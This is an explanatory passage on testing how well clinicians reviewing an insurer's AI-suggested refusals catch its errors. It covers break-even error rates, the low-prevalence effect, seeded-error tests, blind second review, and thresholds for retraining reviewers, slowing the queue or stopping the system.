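For the first team above, e is 5%, d is 40% and f is 1%. Reviewers miss 300 of the 500 wrong suggestions and make 95 of the 9,500 right ones wrong. That leaves 395 errors, compared with 500 without review, so review reduces errors by about a fifth.

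Review reduces the number of errors only if reviewers correct more suggestions than they spoil, which requires e to be higher than f ÷ (d + f). Here the break-even point is 0.01 ÷ 0.41, or about 2.4%. If the vendor reduces the error rate below that point and the reviewers don't change, review will make the results worse. The table also shows that the break-even point rises to 4.8% if reviewers catch only 20% of the errors.

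| System's error rate | Wrong decisions in 10,000 without review | With review, 40% caught | With review, 20% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 395 | 495 |
| 3% | 300 | 277 | 337 |
| 2% | 200 | 218 | 258 |
| 1% | 100 | 159 | 179 |

This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If missing an error does ten times as much harm as spoiling a correct suggestion, and reviewers catch 40% of errors, the break-even error rate falls to about 0.25%. If the insurer's clinicians review only suggested refusals, a third of which are wrong, the error rate is far above break-even under either assumption.

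Organisations often have to assume a value for d when they plan a system. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates AI checks on payments in SNAP, the American food aid programme, and assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors the AI flags. When the simulation combines AI checks with ordinary review, 27 jurisdictions reach the study's target if reviewers correct every flagged error, but only 24 do if they correct 60%. A state that budgets from such a forecast should find out what share of flagged errors its own staff correct.

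### Why reviewers may miss more when errors are rare

The last column of the table matters because reviewers may miss a larger share of errors as the system improves and errors become rarer. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In the classic experiment, by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed a much larger share of hidden tools when few pictures contained one.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People were about equally good at telling targets from other objects whether targets were rare or common, but when targets were rare, they wanted much stronger evidence before reporting one. A reviewer who has seen 200 good suggestions in a row may likewise notice something odd in the next file and decide it is probably nothing.

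The effect was stronger when researchers told people after each picture whether they had been right, perhaps because people who kept hearing that there was no target came to expect none. Without that feedback, people in some sorting tasks showed the opposite effect and reported too many targets. Insurance reviewers rarely learn whether they were right, so the effect may be weaker for them than in the laboratory. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests that the pooled result is somewhat exaggerated.

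Other researchers blame lapses in attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people as they searched for targets present 10% or 50% of the time, and reported their findings in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. If they are right, shorter sessions may help more than telling reviewers to be suspicious.

Checking less can also be sensible when errors are rare. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example in which checking a whole draft takes 27 minutes and missing an error loses ten hours. A full check saves time only if more than 4.5% of drafts (27 ÷ 600) contain an error. In the study, which did not test people, an AI reviewer that knew the true error rate checked more when errors were more common. In a sensitive decision, most of the harm from a missed error falls on someone other than the reviewer, so a reviewer with a long queue has even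 less reason to check.

Caruso and colleagues pooled only visual searches, and nobody has shown that the effect is as large for people reading medical files. Still, a deployer can't assume that reviewers will catch the same share of errors when the system is wrong 1% of the time as they did when it was wrong 5% of the time. As the table shows, a more accurate system is usually better for the people affected, even if reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. But the change in accuracy is a reason to test the reviewers again.

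### Planting known errors

The most direct way to measure detection is to put cases with known wrong suggestions into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports have done this for years with threat image projection, which adds a pre-recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The screener learns immediately whether they found it. American clinical laboratories must similarly process samples for which only the tester knows the correct results. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites both as models for testing the people who oversee AI agents, and notes that no AI company has published such a test of its human reviewers.

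For the insurer, a seeded test could work like this:

1. The insurer collects old requests that its software wrongly suggested refusing, with the right answer from the clinicians' panel. These come from the local accuracy test, so the mistakes are ones the software really makes.
2. Staff change the names, dates and other identifying details, and check that the altered file still makes sense.
3. The software adds two of these files a day to the 81 suggested refusals in the queue, at unpredictable times, and blocks any letter, payment or change to a real patient's record.
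4. The reviewer decides the case as usual, then learns that it was a test and what the right answer was.
5. After 50 working days, the insurer has 100 results and calculates the share caught.

At six minutes a file, the test takes 12 minutes of reviewers' time a day. If they catch 40 of the 100 errors, the true detection rate is probably between about 30% and 50%. Narrowing that to five points either way would take nearly 400 cases. The insurer should also look at each type of mistake separately, since people catch a wrong date far more easily than a misapplied rule. With 25 cases of each type, the margin is about 19 points either way, which is enough to distinguish 80% from 30% but not rates that are much closer together.

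Planting a wrong suggestion in a real patient's live request would be dangerous, because the insurer would cause a wrongful refusal if the reviewer missed it. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends planted anomalies only where the test does not affect anyone. Even a case about an invented patient can do some harm, because it takes time away from real requests and a conscientious clinician may phone the treating doctor about it. The insurer should keep planted cases out of urgent queues. It must also remove them from its statistics and from any data the vendor uses to retrain the model, or the model could learn to repeat the planted errors.

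Reviewers may also recognise the tests. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 professional screeners rate 600 test images from a European airport. The screeners judged that 34% of such images contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The proportion was 65% for images of loose items in a tray and 8% for images of bags. Screeners at that airport found 88% of the planted threats on average. By contrast, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners. The gap is a good reason not to quote a score on planted images as the real detection rate, though it doesn't measure how much planting images inflates detection scores, because the figures come from different tests. Pistillo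 and colleagues also expect such tests to overstate detection, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

Seeding known errors also changes the detection rate it is meant to measure, mostly for the better. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to find a letter that appeared in 10% of displays. The students found more of the real targets when the researchers scattered 50 extra displays with known targets among the 250 real ones. In a later experiment with two targets, the benefit for each target depended on how often the extra displays contained it. Adding test files that lack a physiotherapy note may therefore do little to help a reviewer spot a misread scan.

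More seeds may also make reviewers overturn more good suggestions. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment in which 290 people looked for cancerous cells in images of blood. The cells were present in 20% of the unlabelled images. When the researchers increased the proportion in the test images mixed in with these from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms. Both d and f in the formula above went up, so a deployer that measures only d may think it has improved a review that it has made worse.

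Seeded errors can't measure f, the share of correct suggestions that reviewers wrongly override. Planting correct suggestions is inefficient, because a team that wrongly overrides 1% of them would make only about one such mistake per 100 planted. It is easier to have a panel read the overrides. In the 10,000-case example there are only 295, and the panel would find that 95 were mistakes.

### Reviewing finished cases again

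In a blind second review, the insurer draws a random sample of cases that reviewers have finished, and other clinicians decide them without seeing the software's suggestion or the first decision, much as auditors check work by repeating it. The insurer then compares the new decisions with the software's suggestions and the reviewers' decisions to calculate e, d and f from the same files. The sample must include suggestions that reviewers overturned. If it contains only the refusals the insurer issued, every error the reviewers caught will be missing and the detection rate will appear to be zero.

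With 400 cases and about 4% of decisions wrong after review, the margin of error is roughly two points. The sample measures detection less precisely when errors are rare. At a system error rate of 5%, only about 20 of the 400 suggestions were wrong, so the margin on d is about 21 points. If the insurer instead samples 400 suggested refusals, a third of which are wrong, it has about 133 real errors and a margin of eight points. That is as precise as a seeded test, without planting errors. Seeding is most useful where real errors are too rare to sample.

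The second reviewers can be wrong too, and adding more of them doesn't always help. In a laboratory study that Epping and colleagues analysed, students missed 51.1% of cancerous cells when only 10% of the images contained one, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. Voting cancels out random mistakes but reinforces a mistake that most people make. A panel is less likely to have this problem if it reads a mixture of cases that includes many wrong suggestions.

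Second review usually comes too late to help the people in the sample, and EDPS points out that it does nothing for those outside it. The insurer can avoid some of the harm by holding the sampled refusals for a day, if the deadline allows, and correcting errors before the letters go out. EDPS's checklist gives 10% as an example sampling rate, but precision depends on the number of cases sampled. Ten per cent of 500 decisions is 50, too few for a precise estimate, while 10% of 100,000 is 10,000, more than anyone needs to estimate a single average.

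### Review times, appeals and an unassisted group

Review times are easy to collect for every case. The insurer first times several clinicians as they read real files carefully, then counts how many reviews took less than, say, half the clinicians' typical time. An average would hide rushed reviews, since ten minutes on one file and ten seconds on the next comes to about five minutes each. A long review isn't necessarily a good one, so the insurer should also check whether reviewers who spend longer catch more of the seeded errors.

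Appeals reveal mistakes that nobody thought to plant when testing reviewers. For each successful appeal, someone should check whether the evidence was already in the file when the clinician reviewed it. If it was, the reviewer missed it. Appeals that succeed on later evidence can't be used to judge the review. Because so few patients appeal, appeals can't be used to calculate a detection rate. A drop in appeals could mean that decisions have improved or that patients have given up on appealing.

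None of this shows whether staff would do better without the software. To find out, the insurer can randomly send some requests to clinicians who see no suggestion, then have a panel judge both groups' decisions. With 400 cases in each group and error rates of about 4% and 5%, the margin of error on the difference is nearly three points, so the test could show that the software makes decisions much worse, but not that it makes them modestly better. Reliably detecting a one-point difference would take about 6,700 cases in each group. Smaller tests are still useful for checking staff's skills, and the EDPS's checklist recommends periodically testing people without the system.

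The panel should include outsiders. EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, some of whom received AI recommendations. Participants were no more likely to follow a fair system than an unfair one, and tended to put their company's interests first. An insurer's staff may share a habit of refusing to cover certain treatments, and comparing two groups of them would not reveal it.

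| Method | What it measures | Precision | Main hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 seeded errors | Detection rate | About 10 points either way | Reviewers recognise the tests, or a planted error reaches a real patient |
| Blind review of 400 finished cases | Errors left after review | About 2 points | The second reviewers are wrong too |
| Review times | Whether careful reading was possible | Covers every case, but gives no detection rate | Reviewers leave files open |
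| Appeals | Kinds of error that reviewers miss | No usable rate | Few people appeal |
| 400 cases with suggestions and 400 without | Whether suggestions improve decisions | About 3 points | Both groups share the same habits |

### When to retrain, slow down, narrow or stop

The insurer should decide what it will do about a bad result before it sees one. It should also give the testing to someone who doesn't report to the manager of the review queue, since the PCAOB considers people who test a control less objective if they report to those who run it.

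The accuracy threshold determines the minimum detection rate. In the running example, staff alone wrongly refused 2% of valid requests and the software flags 5%, so reviewers must catch at least 60% of wrong refusals to leave patients no worse off. In a test of 100 seeded cases, the whole 95% interval is above 60% if reviewers catch 70 or more, and below it if they catch 50 or fewer. If the result falls between these, the insurer should run more cases and, to protect patients in the meantime, have a second clinician check each suggested refusal.

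Retraining is the right response when one reviewer does much worse than colleagues with the same kind of files and the same time. Ten seeded cases are not enough to identify that person, because someone who catches four of them could have a true catch rate anywhere from 17% to 69%. A separate test of 50 cases narrows the margin to about 14 points either way. Under EU rules, many airports send screeners who fall below the minimum for remedial training, and they can't return to work until they pass a test. The insurer could do the same, provided it first rules out problems with the screen or the workload.

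If most reviewers do badly and spend less time on each file than a careful reading takes, the insurer should slow the queue before paying for training. It can cap the number of files per shift, as the EDPS checklist suggests, and repeat the seeded test. If detection doesn't improve, lack of time was not the main problem.

When reviewers' misses are concentrated in one type of case, such as those with translated records or those under one coverage rule, the insurer should turn off AI suggestions for only that type and have clinicians decide those requests unaided. It should also reread the refusals of such requests made since reviewers last passed a test.

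The insurer should stop using the suggestions if detection is still clearly below the minimum after these changes, or reviewed decisions are clearly worse than the unassisted group's. ICO's *Human review* advises organisations to have a manual fallback ready for when results fall outside the agreed tolerance, and to agree how long the fallback will last. According to EDPS's checklist, individual reviewers also need the power to halt the system, without fear of reprisal, when they suspect a general fault. After a stop or any change to the model, the insurer should repeat the seeded test before relying on the reviewers.

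The EDPS's checklist says that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not be in production until its designers have fixed it. By that standard, software that is wrong in a third of its suggested refusals should probably not be suggesting refusals, even if the clinicians catch most of the errors.
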